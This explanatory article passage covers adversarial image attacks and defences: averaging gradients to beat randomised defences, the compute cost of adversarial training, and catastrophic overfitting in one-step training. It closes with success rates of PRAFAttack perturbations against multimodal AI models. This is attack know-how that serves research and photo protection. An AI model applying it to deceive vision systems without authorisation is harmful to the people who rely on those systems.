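Some defences add randomness to make the attacker's gradient unreliable. They may resize each image by a random amount, or add noise and then remove it with another network (purification) before classification. An attacker can respond by running the random process many times at each step and averaging the gradients (expectation over transformation).

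Suppose that the true gradient for one pixel value is 0.1 and that the random error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single run then gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 25 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and gives the right sign 84% of the time, and averaging 100 runs gives it 98% of the time. The compute may therefore rise 100-fold while the number of steps stays the same, so a count of steps would not reflect the defence's effect at all. The price of three-encoder PRAFAttack would rise to about 5 cents.

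*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) re-evaluated nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018, including one that resized and padded each image at random, and circumvented seven of them. Many of the nine had looked strong because of gradient masking, and the attacks that broke them used better gradients, not just more steps. NIST cites another study that circumvented 13 more defences with attacks designed for each one.

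The defender also has to do the extra computation, and for every image. Suppose that purification adds 50 passes to each prediction and that a service classifies a million images, 100 of which come from an attacker. The defence then takes 50 million additional passes. If the attacker uses 100 steps and averages 20 runs at each step, attacking the 100 images takes about 20 million passes, less than half as many as the defence adds.

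A randomised defence can still be useful if it comes with a proof of robustness. NIST lists randomised smoothing among the defences that have held up. The method classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. For some images, this guarantees that no perturbation within a certain $\ell_2$ limit can change the result, however much compute the attacker has.

Defences that only increase the work an attack requires may also be useful. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the strategy that reaches their goal with the least effort, and that a defence against attackers with limited knowledge is valuable because such attackers are more common. But making gradient attacks take more work achieves little if blurring the image still works. A developer who relies on such a defence also has to revise the estimate of the work required whenever someone publishes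 a faster attack.

### The defender's steps

Adversarial training uses much more compute on attack steps than an attacker does. An attacker optimises only the images they want to use, but adversarial training attacks every training image on each pass through the data. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 120 passes with ten PGD steps per image take 60 million attack steps, 300 times as many as a 20-step test on the 10,000 test images.

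With ten attack steps, adversarial training takes nearly eight times as much compute as ordinary training. With one attack step, it takes about 1.7 times as much, because each training step uses as much compute as five forward passes, compared with three for ordinary training. If ordinary training cost $1,000, going from ten attack steps to one would save $6,000. Compute would fall to 22% of the ten-step level, compared with the 30% that Hou and colleagues claim for Spiking-PGD.

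*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reviews several ways to train with one-step attacks. One, Free-AT, uses the same backward pass to update the network's weights and perturb the image. The backward pass already runs through nearly the whole network during training, so extending it to the pixels adds little computation.

### When one-step training collapses

One-step training has a well-known failure, catastrophic overfitting. Within a few passes through the data, the network's accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, while its accuracy under FGSM rises sharply and may exceed its accuracy on unaltered images. A developer who tested only with FGSM would therefore mistake the failure for unusually successful training.

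Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the collapse to training with attacks of a fixed size. The network learns to lower the loss at the points where the training attack lands, but not in between. For one network trained with a limit of 8/255, accuracy against FGSM was high for perturbations of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, even though a smaller perturbation should be easier to resist.

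An invented loss curve shows how this can happen. Let $t$ be the number of brightness levels by which FGSM moves every pixel value, and let the loss be

$$L(t) = 0.1 + 0.15\,t\,(8-t)$$

FGSM with a limit of 8 moves the image to $t=8$, where the loss is 0.1, the same as at $t=0$, so the attack appears to have no effect. PGD with steps of 2 levels reaches a loss of 1.9 after one step and 2.5 after two, where the slope is zero. There, the network gives the correct label a probability of only 8%, compared with 90% at $t=0$ and $t=8$.

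SORA, the training method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, adjusts the step size to the curvature. Let $g$ be the gradient before the attack step, $p$ its signs and $g'$ the gradient after the step. The program computes

$$r = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1} \qquad\qquad \alpha^* = \min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big)$$

where $v$ is a running average of $r$ over batches, $\alpha_0$ is a base step size and $\alpha_{\max}$ is an upper limit. The ratio $r$ compares the slope after the step with the slope before it. If the loss is linear, the slope doesn't change, $r$ is 1, and large steps are safe.

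In the invented example, the slope is 1.2 at the start and 0.6 after a move of 2 levels, so $r$ is 0.5. With $\alpha_0 = 2$ and $v = r$, the formula gives a step of $2/(1-0.5) = 4$ levels, which is where the curve peaks. SORA's steps reach the peak only approximately, because a real network's loss is not an exact parabola and SORA draws the step for each pixel value at random between 0 and $\alpha^*$. The random sizes also keep the network from learning to resist only one size of perturbation.

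The same two gradients give an early warning of the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues measure the gradients' cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the gradient keeps its direction. In one FGSM training run, the similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly diverged. Training already computes both gradients, so measuring the similarity takes almost no extra compute. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented the collapse and matched or exceeded the robustness of earlier methods, with the same settings for every dataset and network.

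Other remedies start the attack from a random point, reuse perturbations from earlier passes through the data, or penalise curvature in the loss. You and Lee leave the attack as it is and change what the network learns from it. If $f$ is the list of raw scores for the original image and $f'$ the list for the attacked one, they train on the upper bound

$$L(f') \le L(f) + (f'-f)^\top \nabla_f L(f) + \tfrac14\|f'-f\|_2^2$$

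For example, if the scores for the correct and wrong labels are 2 and 0 before the attack and 0.5 and 1 after it, the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.97, while the bound is 0.13 + 0.30 + 0.81 = 1.24. The last term penalises any large change in the scores, even if the prediction stays correct. You and Lee report that training on the bound made existing one-step methods more robust without much additional time. But the bound applies only to the perturbation the attack found, so it guarantees nothing about stronger perturbations that a one-step attack may have missed.

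### Faster tests and protected photographs

A faster attack also lets a developer test more often. Testing 100 versions of a network with 20-step PGD on 10,000 images takes 40 million passes. Testing them all with full AutoAttack on the same images could take up to 9.7 billion if no attack succeeded on any image. The developer can use the short attack to discard weak versions and save the long one for the few that remain. But if the short attack is FGSM, a network with catastrophic overfitting may score best. The developer should therefore first check that the short and long attacks rank a sample of networks in roughly the same order.

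Some people use adversarial perturbations to protect images from machines. Shahgir and colleagues mention making CAPTCHAs harder for programs to solve, hiding faces from recognition systems and preventing companies from training models on pictures without permission. In such cases, the person running the attack may be the photographs' owner, without access to a graphics processor.

If a phone carried out one trillion useful operations a second, protecting 100 photographs would take 95 minutes with 300 steps of three-encoder PRAFAttack. It would take about 17 minutes with 50 steps from a SPARK start, and 37 seconds with SPARK alone. Many people would wait 37 seconds but not an hour and a half. A photo service that wanted to protect 100 million pictures would need as much compute as an attacker with that many images, but the service is more likely to have that many.

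Making attacks faster doesn't solve the harder problem of making the protection last. A photograph may stay online for years, and the owner can't replace copies others have saved. Whoever collects it can try several models, wait for a newer one or process the picture to remove the perturbation. With five encoders and a SPARK start, PRAFAttack succeeded on 49.6% of ObjectNet pairs against Claude Opus 5.5 but only 17.3% against GPT-6.1 Sol. These rates may understate the protection, since they count only descriptions that match a chosen target, and a person hiding a photograph needs only a wrong description.
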